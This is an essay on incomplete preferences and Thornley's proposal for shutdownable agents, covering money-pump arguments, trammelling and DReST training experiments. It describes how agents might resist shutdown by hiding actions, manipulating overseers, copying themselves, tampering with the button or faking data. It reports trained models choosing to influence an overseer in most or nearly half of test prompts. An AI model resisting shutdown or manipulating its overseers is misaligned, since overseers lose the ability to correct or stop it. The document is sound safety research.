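| All the plans the agent's preferences permit, across several trees | No | A and A+ would both have to tie with B |
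| Any behaviour, with a function over whole histories | Yes, even if the agent pursues dominated strategies | The function can reward whatever the agent does |

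## Checking whether an agent would complete its own preferences

An agent can start out with preferential gaps and lose them later. It might make a commitment, or rewrite part of itself, to gain a preference where it had none. Its past choices might also rule out more and more of its later options. If capable agents tend to go through either process, defenders of the coherence argument could accept that agents with gaps can avoid dominated strategies and still predict that advanced agents will end up maximising a utility function.

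### A committee whose members can each veto

Wentworth (2019), in *Why Subagents?*, modelled a system with gaps in its preferences as a committee that changes nothing without a unanimous vote. In his example, two members are choosing a pizza. One wants pepperoni, with or without mushrooms, and the other wants mushrooms, with or without pepperoni. They will trade a plain cheese pizza for one with either topping, and a pizza with one topping for a pizza with both. But they won't trade a pepperoni pizza for a mushroom pizza, or a mushroom pizza for a pepperoni pizza.

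The committee follows the status-quo rule. Wentworth distinguished this rule from indifference, because an indifferent committee would swap back and forth as long as it cost nothing. He also noted that such a committee can represent any preferences that contain no cycles. Each member supplies one ordering of the options, so the smallest committee has as many members as there are orderings in the smallest set that Dushnik and Miller asked about. In the running example, the members are the two scoring functions.

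Wentworth wanted the model for systems whose preferences depend on their history. His main example was a financial market, where the distribution of wealth depends on past events and traders don't give each other money for nothing. The market therefore has no preference between two distributions of wealth, and no single utility function describes it, even though markets are the standard example of a system that is hard to exploit. He concluded that we could replace a single utility function with a committee in many models, including models of people, but he left the case of uncertainty open.

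### The pizza contract

Four years later, Wentworth and Lorell argued in *Why Not Subagents?* that the committee does make a mistake. They credit the argument to the AI safety researcher Nate Soares, who pointed out that traders can sign contracts as well as exchange goods. He argued that once they sign contracts, the market becomes a utility maximiser.

Wentworth and Lorell cast themselves as the committee and give their utilities for five pizzas.

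| Pizza | Lorell | Wentworth |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

Wentworth and Lorell both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But Wentworth vetoes any move from mushroom to anchovy, and Lorell vetoes any move from anchovy to pepperoni, so they can't get from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy. Under the contract, Wentworth will let them trade mushroom for anchovy, and in return Lorell will let them trade anchovy for pepperoni.

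To see what this gains them, suppose they start with either mushroom or anchovy and receive one offer, which is anchovy if they have mushroom and pepperoni if they have anchovy. The table shows what happens when they start with mushroom half the time and when they start with it a quarter of the time.

| Chance of starting with mushroom | Policy | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | Lorell's expected utility | Wentworth's expected utility |
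|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | Refuse both offers | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 1/2 | Accept both offers | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2.5 | 2 |
| 1/4 | Refuse both offers | 1/4 | 3/4 | 0 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| 1/4 | Accept both offers | 0 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 2.25 | 2.5 |
| 1/4 | Accept anchovy always, pepperoni one time in three | 0 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 2.75 | 1.5 |

When the chances are equal, accepting both offers moves a probability of one half from mushroom to pepperoni and leaves the chance of anchovy at one half. Each of them gains 0.5. The agent with the egg and the album made the same kind of gain by always swapping instead of never swapping.

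When they start with anchovy three-quarters of the time, the simple contract is bad for Lorell because they give up anchovy, his favourite, too often. Wentworth and Lorell solve this by making the contract random. If Lorell waives his veto with a probability of one in three, the chance of anchovy stays at three-quarters. A probability of 0.25 moves from mushroom to pepperoni, and Wentworth and Lorell each gain 0.25.

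The general proof works the same way. Suppose both of them always waive their vetoes. If that makes anchovy more common than it was before the contract, we lower the probability that Wentworth waives his. If it makes anchovy less common, we lower the probability that Lorell waives his. The frequency of anchovy changes continuously with these probabilities, so some probability restores its original frequency exactly, leaving only a shift from mushroom to pepperoni.

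Wentworth and Lorell claim that an agent with "strongly incomplete" preferences can always find an improvement of this kind. In their view, only strong incompleteness rules out a utility function. They infer that strongly incomplete preferences are unstable, because the agent gains by signing a contract or making a commitment, and that only an agent that maximises a utility function has no further reason to change.

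They don't specify which function. In the uneven case, Lorell and Wentworth both gain if Lorell waives his veto with any probability between one in six and two in three. Wentworth prefers a probability near the top of that range and Lorell one near the bottom, so they still have to bargain. One commenter noted that contracts can be expensive, and cited the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem, which shows that rational traders with private information can't always reach an efficient deal. This is a greater obstacle for a market than for a single agent, whose "members" don't need to keep secrets from one another.

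Another commenter doubted that a random contract is enough. Suppose offers of pepperoni for anchovy come three times as often as offers of anchovy for mushroom, so the pair accepts pepperoni one time in three. If they get one offer of each kind, in the right order, they could move from mushroom to pepperoni for certain, but under this contract they do so only a third of the time. The reply was that this contract needn't be the best one. If any contract improves on the original preferences, keeping those preferences is a dominated strategy, and the agent may complete them in a better way.

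### The limits Wentworth and Lorell admit

*Why Not Subagents?* gives an intuitive argument and asks others to make it rigorous. It assumes a finite set of states and a committee that accepts a trade if and only if it prefers the result. The members therefore ignore the future whenever they trade, which is odd because they think ahead when they sign the contract. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that this fits a system designed by someone with foresight, or one shaped by evolution or by stochastic gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks.

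If the members also look ahead when they trade, a pizza's value depends on what they might exchange it for. If many vegetarians want to trade sausage for mushroom, mushroom becomes valuable, but it loses that value as time runs out. The members would then need to commit to a policy that takes new information into account, not to a fixed ranking of pizzas. They may also disagree about which offers are likely. In that case, no contract may look good to both, though they could perhaps bet on their disagreement.

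The argument also fails if one of the necessary offers has no chance of being made. If nobody will ever offer pepperoni for anchovy, Lorell has nothing to give Wentworth in return for his veto. This matters for decisions that an agent can't reverse. In one commenter's example, two castaways wait for a boat that will save only one of them, and whoever gives up the place on the boat can't get it back in a later trade.

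Completeness alone also doesn't make an agent an expected utility maximiser, because independence is a separate axiom. When someone raised this, the reply from Wentworth's side was that he hadn't looked into it much.

### Whether the gain requires complete preferences

Thornley replied in the comments that the contract improves on one way of choosing, the status-quo rule applied without foresight. An agent that follows the Caprice Rule compares whole plans, so it makes the improvement without a contract. In the even version of the pizza case, there are four policies that involve no randomising:

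- refuse both offers, which gives Lorell 2 and Wentworth 1.5;
- accept both, which gives them 2.5 and 2;
- accept only anchovy, which gives them 3 and 1;
- accept only pepperoni, which gives them 1.5 and 2.5.

Accepting both offers is better for each of them than refusing both, and no policy on the list beats any of the three policies other than refusing both. An agent with gaps therefore only has to avoid refusing both. It can pick any of the other three policies now and a different one in a new situation. Some utility function fits whichever policy it picks, as the last section showed for single plans, but the agent hasn't permanently adopted that function.

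Wentworth and Lorell can still say that the status-quo rule is wasteful, and that a designer who wants an agent with gaps shouldn't use it. But they drew the stronger conclusion that "non-dominated strategy implies utility maximization", which doesn't follow if the agent can stop wasting opportunities while keeping its gaps.

Thornley thinks Wentworth and Lorell can't rescue their argument by restricting it to agents that don't look ahead. An agent that looks ahead can use the Caprice Rule, while one that doesn't may keep A when giving it up would have led to A+. But the agent that doesn't look ahead never finds out about A+, so the loss gives it no reason to change its preferences. Thornley compares this agent to someone who doesn't buy a lottery ticket that, unknown to them, would have won.

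This seems right about the agent's own reasons, but other pressures can change an agent. One commenter observed that a short-sighted agent with cyclic preferences might not mind cycling either, because it satisfies its preferences at every step. We would expect a process outside the agent that penalises losses to remove the cycle. Thornley accepts that a designer with foresight could complete a short-sighted agent's preferences, and that gradient descent might make this hard to avoid. He replies that the coherence argument was supposed to show that agents would do this themselves. He adds that human designers who want gaps can try to keep them.

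Even a designer with foresight doesn't always gain by settling a choice in advance. Thornley imagines two trees that both begin with a choice between A and B. In one, taking B leads to an offer of A+. In the other, taking A leads to an offer of B+. The agent can't tell them apart, and each is equally likely. If it takes A with probability p, its chance of ending up with the plain version of something it could have had with an extra dollar is

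0.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5.

The designer can't change this by making the agent always take A or always take B. If the tree that leads to A+ has a probability of 0.6, always taking B reduces the chance of the loss to 0.4. To reduce it further, the designer has to give the agent foresight, but an agent with foresight can avoid the loss without complete preferences.

Some commitments would still help in the even case. If the agent tosses a coin between A and B and then refuses any later offer, its expected scores are (5, 5). Accepting the later offer would raise them to (5.5, 5.5). Thornley's example therefore shows only that the agent gains nothing from a fixed preference between A and B. He also points out that designers can have reasons to commit agents whose preferences are already complete, for example to trade down to mushroom pizza when many vegetarians are around. He suggests that the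 pizza argument may be more about the value of commitment than about gaps in preferences.

### Offers an agent cannot predict

Wentworth's main answer to Thornley was that an agent can think ahead without knowing which trades will come. For example, when he and Lorell trade mushroom for anchovy, they don't know if anyone will offer them pepperoni. He suspected that the Caprice Rule relies on small decision trees, which implicitly give most trades a probability of zero, and that these trees are a poor model of the world. He also noticed that in all of Thornley's counterexamples, the agent is indifferent between keeping its original preferences and completing them.

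Thornley answers, as he did for the tree with the uncertain offer, that the agent can treat each option as a lottery, and he adds that this works for trees of any size. His dilemma still applies if the agent's model of the future contains mistakes. Either the agent knows that a better lottery is available and takes it, or it doesn't know and so has no reason to change its preferences.

So chance events alone don't make the pizza argument work. But an agent has more reason to coordinate its choices in a large and varied world, and if it coordinates all of them under one plan, it will act as if its preferences were complete wherever it might go. Wentworth's point therefore applies most strongly to an agent that plans its whole life at once. An agent that keeps discovering options it had never considered is harder to assess, and most of Petersen's theorems on the subject are about that kind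 of agent.

### How past choices can close a gap

One commenter suspected that the Caprice Rule would complete an agent's preferences even without a contract signed at the start, though more slowly than a contract would, because each choice across a preferential gap adds a new preference. Thornley partly agreed, but said that the agent's preferences would become complete only after it had chosen from a wide enough range of options, which might take a very long time or never happen.

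Petersen calls this process trammelling. Suppose an agent turns down an egg with five dollars, at (15, 5), to keep the album, at (0, 10). If it refuses everything worse than what it has turned down, it can no longer swap the album for the plain egg or for an egg with up to four dollars. Its gaps between the album and those eggs no longer affect what it does. It may still swap the album for an egg with five dollars or more.

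In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen and Chen argue that trammelling doesn't occur when the agent knows its decision tree, including any chance events, because its later choices follow from the plan it picked at the start, not from a preference it has acquired since. Petersen describes this as a conceptual argument, not a theorem.

His theorems cover agents that are unaware of part of the decision tree. Such an agent may reach what it took to be the end and find that it has another decision to make, one it had never considered rather than one it had thought unlikely.

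If the new decision involves only outcomes the agent already knew it could reach, nothing changes. Suppose it chose B over A, thinking the choice was final, and then finds it can swap B for A. Both outcomes were acceptable when it started, so it may take either. Proposition 7 generalises this to every tree without chance events, for agents that use Dynamic Strong Maximality (DSM). The proof relies on the principle that an option acceptable on a large menu remains acceptable on any smaller menu that includes it.

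New outcomes can limit what the agent may choose. If the agent finds that it can swap B for A−, which it hadn't known about, it has to keep B, because it knew earlier that it could have had A. Petersen extends DSM to these cases with a rule he calls Global-DSM, which compares the agent's options with one another and with what it knew it could have had before, but not with anything that has since become available on branches it can no longer reach.

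Two further results limit how much this rule can narrow the agent's choices. Both hold when preferences are transitive and there are no chance events, however the agent's awareness grows.

- **Proposition 8:** the agent may choose freely among the available options if there are gaps between all of them and it strictly prefers no other outcome in the tree to any of them.
- **Proposition 9:** the number of options among which the agent is sure to remain free is at least the number of comparability classes.

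A comparability class is a group of options that the agent can compare with one another but not with any option outside the group. In the running example, the three A-type options form one class and the two B-type options form another. The agent can turn down A+ or B+ as often as it likes and still be free to choose either, because neither class contains a better option that it could have turned down.

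This limits trammelling by guaranteeing that the agent never completes its preferences. But the guarantee may cover few of the agent's options. If there were a hundred versions of the egg and a hundred versions of the album, each with a different amount of money, Proposition 9 would still guarantee a gap only between the best egg and the best album. The agent might keep many more gaps in practice, depending on what it had turned down.

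Proposition 9 also requires comparability to be transitive, meaning that if the agent can compare X with Y and Y with Z, it can also compare X with Z. The pizza committee fails this condition because it ranks sausage above both mushroom and anchovy but can't compare mushroom with anchovy. The running example also fails if we add an egg with ten dollars, because the agent prefers that to both the plain egg and the album, which it can't compare with each other. Comparability classes suit agents whose gaps remain however much one option improves, but many ordinary gaps close when one option improves enough.

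Petersen acknowledges that he hasn't dealt with agents that face both chance events and options they haven't considered, though he suspects the combination wouldn't change much. He also doesn't give a complete theory of choice for unaware agents, which nobody has managed even for agents with complete preferences.

### Wentworth's objection to the definition

Wentworth thinks Petersen's definition of trammelling makes the result less useful. In his view, if the agent selects a plan at the start and then acts as though its preferences were complete, all the trammelling has happened at the first moment, even if nobody could have predicted which plan it would select. Under Petersen's definition, we could watch an agent's preferences become complete over the years and deny that it was trammelled because we hadn't known in advance how they would turn out.

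Petersen answers that picking a plan doesn't reduce the number of plans that were acceptable when the agent picked. If A and B are both acceptable, the agent doesn't mind whether it gets A, B, or an even chance of either, so it has no motive to spend resources making one of them more likely.

Wentworth accepted Petersen's point that choices often leave preferences undetermined, but he was asking whether an agent that uses DSM would have gaps in its *revealed* preferences. These would be gaps that its behaviour showed without anyone having to limit its abilities or simplify its environment. Petersen offered his bounds as grounds for optimism, but noted that an agent built for a particular purpose might need rules besides DSM.

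Another commenter used the sweetening tree to press Wentworth's point. DSM permits the agent to end up with B or A+, but to get either, it must first swap A for B. A later offer in the tree has thus made the agent reliably choose one of these incomparable options over the other. Petersen replied that neither final outcome is mandatory.

Both descriptions of the tree are correct, but the agent's freedom over the final step offers little reassurance to an observer who cares about the intermediate one. Petersen's result offers similarly limited reassurance about Wentworth's objection concerning plans. Petersen has shown that an agent's choices needn't gradually reduce its freedom, and his bounds matter most when the agent keeps meeting options it didn't foresee. But they don't stop the agent from committing at the start to a plan that settles everything it does foresee.

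### An agent that doesn't mind closing its gaps

Contracts and trammelling aside, an agent might complete its preferences simply because it has no reason not to. Thornley considers this a serious limitation of agents with gaps. Agents usually have a reason to protect the preferences they have. If an agent prefers X to Y and someone offers to reverse that preference, it should refuse, because afterwards it would choose Y when it could have had X. But if it has a gap between X and Y, and someone offers to make it prefer X, it can foresee only that it would choose X. It doesn't disprefer that to anything else it could have done, so it has no objection to the change. (An agent that was indecisive in Danan's sense would be different, because it would strictly prefer to postpone the choice.)

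The philosopher Tim L. Williamson argues that agents with gaps in their preferences will often prefer to keep them, because closing a gap would lead them to choose between other options in ways that look bad to them now. Thornley wasn't persuaded by a short version of the argument but hadn't yet studied the longer one.

Closing gaps one at a time can create a cycle. Suppose the agent decides to prefer B to A+, and later decides to prefer A to B. It still prefers A+ to A, so its preferences are now cyclic and it would pay to trade its way back to where it started. An agent that foresaw this would have a good reason to refuse at least one of the changes. But a completion, by definition, contains no such cycle and keeps every strict preference the agent already has. An agent that closed all its gaps together in this way would never choose an option over one it currently prefers. This suggests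 that Williamson needs more than the danger of cycles to show that an agent would resist a full completion, though it doesn't refute him, since his argument may not rely on that danger.

Thornley has also considered training an agent to value its current pattern of preferences for its own sake, although he wouldn't want to rely on this. An agent that is indifferent to the gaps in its preferences may have no reason to close them, and if changing itself has any downside, it has a reason to leave them alone. The danger is that it would also do nothing to stop some other pressure from closing them.

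Simplicity might be one such pressure. A commenter on *Why Not Subagents?* argued that an agent with gaps, even infinitely many, is very close to one with complete preferences, because it lacks only a function for breaking ties, which would be easy to describe. The gaps would last only if the agent's creators avoided giving it such a function and the agent was stable enough never to adopt one. One can make a similar argument about DSM. Anyone able to build an agent that follows the rule could build an equally capable one with complete preferences, which wouldn't need the rule or a memory of which plans used to be acceptable.

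This is plausible as a claim about what developers will find easy, and nothing in Petersen's theorems counts against it. But it doesn't show that an agent with gaps would perform worse, and a developer who wanted the gaps might well accept the extra work. The commenter also expected different tie-breaking functions to produce similar behaviour, because the agent is already close to indifferent. That is true of a tie, but a gap can be wide. In the running example, the gap between the egg and the album remains after a sweetening of nine dollars, and the function we add determines whether the agent always takes the egg or always takes the album.

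## Applying the test to agents meant to accept shutdown

An agent with almost any goal has a reason to stay switched on, and a capable one could resist shutdown by hiding what it is doing, manipulating its overseers or copying itself to another server. Thornley proposes building agents with preferential gaps that remain however much either option is improved. These agents would pursue their goals but never give up anything to change when they are shut down.

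### Why complete preferences get in the way

A trajectory is, roughly, one possible life of the agent, and its length is the number of timesteps before shutdown. Let S be a short trajectory, L a long one, and L+ a trajectory as long as L that the agent strictly prefers to L. To have no reason to hasten or delay its shutdown, the agent must have no preference between S and L and none between S and L+. If its preferences are complete, having no preference means being indifferent. But if it is indifferent between S and L, by transitivity it strictly prefers L+ to S.

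Commenting on LessWrong as EJT, Thornley applies the argument to an agent with complete and transitive preferences whose plans must pass a human check. If the agent has no preference between shutdown and plan A, it prefers a better plan, A+, to shutdown and may try to help A+ pass. If it instead has no preference between shutdown and A+, it prefers shutdown to A and may try to make A fail. So the agent can be neutral about shutdown in every case only if it never prefers one trajectory to another of the same length, which would make it useless.

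In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) therefore proposes training agents to have Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST. A POST-agent has preferences between many pairs of trajectories of the same length, and none between trajectories of different lengths. Ten dollars was enough to create a preference between the egg and the album, but no improvement to a trajectory makes a POST-agent prefer it to one of a different length. The proposal is a backstop in case developers fail to give the agent the right goals, since even a POST-agent that cared only about making paperclips would let people shut it down.

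### What an observer would need to see

In the exchange below *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Wentworth described the behaviour that the proposal has to produce. The agent should decline any offer that lets it spend resources to get its shutdown button pressed or to keep it from being pressed. But it should still spend resources to get a better outcome among those where the button is pressed, and among those where it isn't. If the offers connect enough pairs of outcomes, no complete ordering fits this behaviour, so it reveals a gap in the agent's preferences.

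Petersen broadly agreed that the desired behaviour implies a gap, but his theorems use a different test. It considers which options were permissible before the agent chose, and treats an arbitrary choice among them as the sign of a gap. He acknowledged that shutdown doesn't require arbitrary choice. His limits on trammelling should carry over to Thornley's proposal if the agent can compare all trajectories of the same length, since those trajectories then form a comparability class. But Petersen hadn't yet worked out how an agent would behave if it followed both his rule and Thornley's conditions.

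An agent can pass Petersen's test and fail Wentworth's. Suppose it tosses a coin at the start to choose between a plan that leaves the shutdown button alone and a plan that gives something up to disable it. Both plans are permissible, but the agent will disable the button half the time. The proposal therefore needs the widest reading of "acts as if", which covers what the agent would do across many possible offers. If the agent would decline every offer to give something up to change the time of its shutdown, it doesn't matter whether some utility function fits one run or one plan.

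### Crossing a gap to reach something better

The pizza contract suggests why a far-sighted agent might accept such offers. One commenter imagined an agent with a 10 per cent chance of A+, a 40 per cent chance of A− and a 50 per cent chance of B. By moving probability into B and out again, the agent could get a better lottery, with the chances of A+ and A− swapped and the chance of B still at 50 per cent. But if B is the outcome where someone presses the button, the agent would have tampered with the button, first making a press more likely and then making it less likely.

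The commenter used the example to sum up Thornley's earlier argument that resisting shutdown uses up resources. On the commenter's reading, the exchange therefore replaces the agent's chance of B with a 50 per cent chance of something slightly worse. Thornley had also argued that trammelling can only create preferences where there were gaps, and can't reverse a strict preference. If the agent already strictly prefers to leave the button alone, trammelling won't change that.

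The commenter doubted that tampering always requires the agent to give something up. An agent might have spare computing time, or find it easier to invent data for its overseers than to collect it. If the button needed maintenance, letting it break would take less effort than keeping it working. The commenter also pointed out that an agent may refuse an exchange that is "not strictly better", but doesn't have to. In a later paper, Thornley tries to show that the agent will always refuse when tampering would require it to give something up.

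### From random choice to neutrality

In that paper, Thornley defines preference by behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it would always choose X, and lacks a preference if it would choose between them at random. The worry is that if a POST-agent chooses at random between a short life and a long one, it might resist shutdown half the time.

His answer is that a competent agent in the real world never faces that choice. Whatever it does, it gives every possible length some probability. Resisting might mean a 1 per cent chance of early shutdown and allowing it a 99 per cent chance, but neither rules out any length. He calls two lotteries "same-length" if they give positive probability to exactly the same lengths. The argument then runs:

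1. A POST-agent has preferences only between same-length lotteries. This follows from POST and three further conditions. One is Negative Dominance, and the others rule out cycles of preference and certain arbitrary patterns.
2. If an agent lacks a preference between several lotteries, it prefers not to pay to shift probability between them. Suppose an ice cream shop spins a wheel to choose your flavour, and you have no preference between any of the flavours. You wouldn't bribe the staff to bias the wheel.
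3. The agent is therefore neutral. Between two same-length lotteries, it always chooses the one that is at least as good conditional on every length and better conditional on at least one.
4. It never chooses an option if it prefers another available one, so it never resists shutdown when some way of allowing shutdown is better in this sense.

The paperclip agent shows how neutrality works.

| Option | Shutdown after one timestep | Shutdown after two timesteps | Expected paperclips |
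|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 paperclip (probability 0.9) | 3 paperclips (probability 0.1) | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 paperclips (probability 0.1) | 2 paperclips (probability 0.9) | 1.8 |

An agent that maximised expected paperclips would resist shutdown. A neutral agent compares the options separately for each trajectory length, finds that resisting would leave it with one fewer paperclip at every length, and so allows shutdown.

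The result covers only cases where resisting has a downside for the agent, which Thornley thinks is almost all of them. He discusses an agent that builds its factory on top of the only shutdown button because the site is convenient, and recommends having several buttons. He also considers an agent that would treat its own survival as evidence that it is powerful, and so expects more paperclips if it resists and survives. He argues that surviving after hardly any resistance would be even stronger evidence of power, so the agent would put very little effort into resisting and would almost certainly fail. Developers can add to the downside by training agents to dislike resisting shutdown. These replies don't fully answer the commenter's examples. If deceiving the overseers takes less effort than informing them, the easiest course of action is itself a way of resisting. *Revisiting the shutdown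 problem* (2026) describes neutrality as removing one source of resistance, the attempt to live longer for the sake of future gains.

### Ignoring the probability of each length

Neutrality doesn't tell the agent whether to invest. Suppose it can earn its user a dollar now and nothing later, or nothing now and three dollars later if it is still running. Earning the dollar now is better if shutdown comes early, and investing is better if it comes late. Thornley therefore derives a stronger condition, Neutrality+, by which the agent always chooses X over Y if they are same-length lotteries over finitely many lengths and

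Σ uₗ(Xₗ) > Σ uₗ(Yₗ).

The sums run over the possible lengths l. Xₗ is what lottery X yields conditional on length l, and uₗ is the agent's utility function for lotteries of that length. An expected utility maximiser would multiply each term by the probability of l given its choice, but this agent leaves that probability out. Investing scores 0 + 3 and taking the dollar scores 1 + 1, so the agent invests.

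To derive Neutrality+, Thornley assumes the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms within each length, transitivity, and a weak form of Independence. He also needs a way to compare gains at different lengths, which training can supply. For example, developers can make the agent indifferent between two lotteries:

- an even chance of an extra dollar in a short life or no extra dollar in a long one;
- an even chance of no extra dollar in a short life or an extra dollar in a long one.

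This makes a dollar count equally at both lengths, but the agent still has no preference between a short life and a long one.

The proof covers cases where X has the higher total but does worse than Y at some lengths. We first replace X with a slightly worse lottery in which every length is equally likely. We then move utility between lengths, in steps that leave the agent indifferent, until the lottery is better than Y at every length. Neutrality and transitivity then imply that the agent prefers X to Y.

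The agent's preferences over same-length lotteries are therefore complete. If it faces only such lotteries once deployed, its preferences have no gaps among the options it meets. This is partly why Thornley dropped his earlier name for the idea, the Incomplete Preferences Proposal. Gaps elsewhere in its preferences matter because they lead the agent to ignore the probabilities of different lengths.

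So a single formula represents the deployed agent, but the formula isn't expected utility under the agent's own beliefs. The agent behaves like an expected utility maximiser that is certain it can't affect when it is shut down, even though it may know that it can.

### Whether neutral agents pursue dominated strategies

In a single choice between lotteries, a neutral+ agent never picks a lottery if another has higher expected utility on every utility function that fits its preferences among outcomes of the same length. These functions can favour any length by any amount, so one lottery can have higher expected utility on all of them only if both lotteries give each length the same probability. The better lottery must then be at least as good conditional on every length and better conditional on at least one, so the agent already prefers it. For the same reason, the agent never picks a lottery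 that is worse by statewise or stochastic dominance.

A neutral agent's choices can still be bad for its user. In one of Thornley's examples, an agent can work for $1 or steal $2. If it survives to the next timestep it earns another $100, but stealing makes its chance of surviving 1 per cent instead of 99 per cent. Working is worth $100 on average and stealing $3, yet a neutral agent steals, because stealing pays a dollar more whether or not the agent survives. Thornley accepts this as a drawback of the proposal and replies that people could shut the agent down and retrain it to avoid illegal acts.

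A series of choices raises a harder problem. Suppose a fair coin decides whether a long life or a short one would go well. After the toss, the agent can leave the shutdown button alone or give up one point to change the odds.

| Coin | Leave the button alone | Pay to change the odds |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | 50% short, worth 0; 50% long, worth 10 | 10% short, worth −1; 90% long, worth 9 |
| Tails | 50% short, worth 10; 50% long, worth 0 | 90% short, worth 9; 10% long, worth −1 |

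Whichever way the coin lands, paying makes the outcome one point worse at each length, so the neutral agent leaves the button alone, as Wentworth asked. But before the toss, both policies give an even chance of a short or a long life. Leaving the button alone is worth 5 on average at each length and always paying is worth 8, so at that stage the agent prefers the policy of always paying.

No expected utility maximiser has this pattern of preferences, because it violates Independence. An agent with gaps has to give up either Independence or Negative Dominance, and Thornley keeps Negative Dominance. The criteria from earlier give different verdicts on leaving the button alone:

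| Criterion | Does always paying beat leaving the button alone? |
|---|---|
| Statewise dominance | No, since paying sometimes yields 9 where the agent would have had 10 |
| Pseudodominance | No; the reverse holds if paying only ever delays shutdown after heads and hastens it after tails |
| Stochastic dominance | No, because only leaving the button alone offers a chance of 10 |
| All expected utilities | Yes, because each length is equally likely under both policies and worth more on average if the agent pays |

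This is the never-swap policy with trajectory lengths in place of the egg and the album. At the start, the Caprice Rule would rule out the policy of leaving the button alone, so the agent would pay after at least one result of the toss.

Thornley discusses a related problem he calls managing the news. Before a coin toss, a neutral agent may want to build a robot that will resist shutdown on its behalf if the coin lands heads. He replies that the agent can do this only if it can bind itself in advance, since once the coin has landed it no longer prefers to resist. Binding itself takes resources, and he expects the method that uses the fewest to be easy for people to notice.

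But he also relies on agents sticking to their plans, which lets them keep their gaps and still avoid money pumps. In the coin example, an agent that stuck to its favourite plan would pay to delay its shutdown after heads. The proposal therefore seems to need agents that let a plan decide between options only when they have no preference between them. Such an agent would keep B in the souring tree and leave the button alone in the coin example, but before the toss it would have preferred the plan to pay for a delay after heads. Petersen's theorems about chance don't cover this agent, because its preferences violate Independence and no set of expected utilities can represent such preferences.

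### Training agents to choose lengths at random

Thornley and four colleagues reported the first experiments in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (2024). They trained simple agents to collect coins in a gridworld, a small grid of cells that an agent moves through one step at a time. A button in the grid delays shutdown. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) describes the method and extends it to neural networks and a language model.

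The reward scheme is called DReST, for Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories. The agent plays the same gridworld many times in a row. In run i, a coin of value c earns

λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m.

Here λ is a constant between 0 and 1, a is the number of earlier runs in which the agent chose the same length, k is the number of available lengths, and m is the most that the agent could collect at its chosen length. Dividing by m means that the best short trajectory and the best long one start with equal rewards. The other factor penalises repetition. With two lengths and λ = 0.9, if an agent chose the long trajectory in its first run, its reward in the second is multiplied by about 0.95 if it chooses long again and by about 1.05 if it chooses short. It would do well to alternate, but it can't see or remember its earlier choices, so its best option is to choose at random.

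The experimenters measure neutrality and usefulness. Neutrality is the entropy of the agent's choice of length. With two lengths, it is 1 if the agent chooses each equally often and 0 if it always chooses the same one. Usefulness is the share of the available coin value that the agent collects, given the length it chose. The 2024 paper proved that any policy that maximises the expected DReST reward over more than one run has the highest possible score on both measures. Its experiments used a single gridworld and a basic learning algorithm that stores its policy in a table.

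Cullen and colleagues trained neural networks on 976 gridworlds with two standard algorithms, PPO and A2C, and tested them on 200 gridworlds with designs not used in training. They also fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, on 400 written descriptions of similar choices, and tested it on 1,000 more with higher coin values. The table compares average results over five training runs for DReST and for an ordinary reward equal to the value of the coins.

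| Agent | Usefulness, ordinary reward | Usefulness, DReST | Neutrality, ordinary reward | Neutrality, DReST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.667 | 0.742 | 0 | 0.747 |
| A2C | 0.635 | 0.742 | 0 | 0.769 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0 | 0.966 |

The DReST networks were more useful than the ordinary networks in new gridworlds, though less useful in the gridworlds they had trained on. Cullen and colleagues suspect that choosing at random kept the DReST networks from overfitting. The language model took noticeably longer to reach full usefulness with DReST than with the ordinary reward.

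### What random choice shows about gaps

An indifferent agent may also choose at random, so random choice in a single gridworld doesn't reveal a preferential gap unless the agent still chooses at random after one option is slightly improved. The language model's test comes close to checking this. The coin on the long trajectory was worth between 1 and 25 points more than the coin on the short one, and the model's high average neutrality means that it usually chose each length about half the time. It also always took the better coin available at its chosen length. If it had been indifferent between a short trajectory worth 30 and a long one worth 31, it should have strictly preferred a long one worth 55. The results therefore fit a preferential gap better than indifference. But all the prompts followed one template, so the model may have learned how to answer one type of question rather than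 a general pattern of preferences.

Even a real gap wouldn't show that the agent will refuse to give something up for a different trajectory length. Thornley expects that agents with such gaps will refuse, as people do. He also argues that training will encourage this, because if an agent chooses at random between two cups of coffee, its user probably doesn't care which it brings and won't want it to bribe the barista for one of them. That argument is less convincing for trajectory lengths, because the agent chooses between those at random because its developers rewarded it for doing so, and its user may care a great deal how long it keeps working.

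In one relevant test, Cullen and colleagues gave the language model 100 prompts in which it could influence a human overseer. Doing so offered a higher expected reward but reduced oversight, while the alternative offered more reward conditional on trajectory length. The model trained with the ordinary reward chose to influence the overseer 91 per cent of the time, and the DReST model 47 per cent. The reduction is large, but a neutral agent should never have chosen to influence the overseer. We would expect a rate near one half from a model that had learned to randomise between lengths but had not learned to avoid giving up reward conditional on length to make one length more likely. Cullen and colleagues plan to test Neutrality+ directly, in environments that involve chance, and to try the method on more complex agents.

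*ShutdownMod* (2026) tests whether agents shut down once asked, using more realistic tasks. It inserts a shutdown request into recordings of AI agents at work and lets the agent check that the request is genuine before deciding whether to stop. To detect the gap that Wentworth described, a test would also have to let the agent give something up to make the request more or less likely, and vary what the agent stood to gain at each length.
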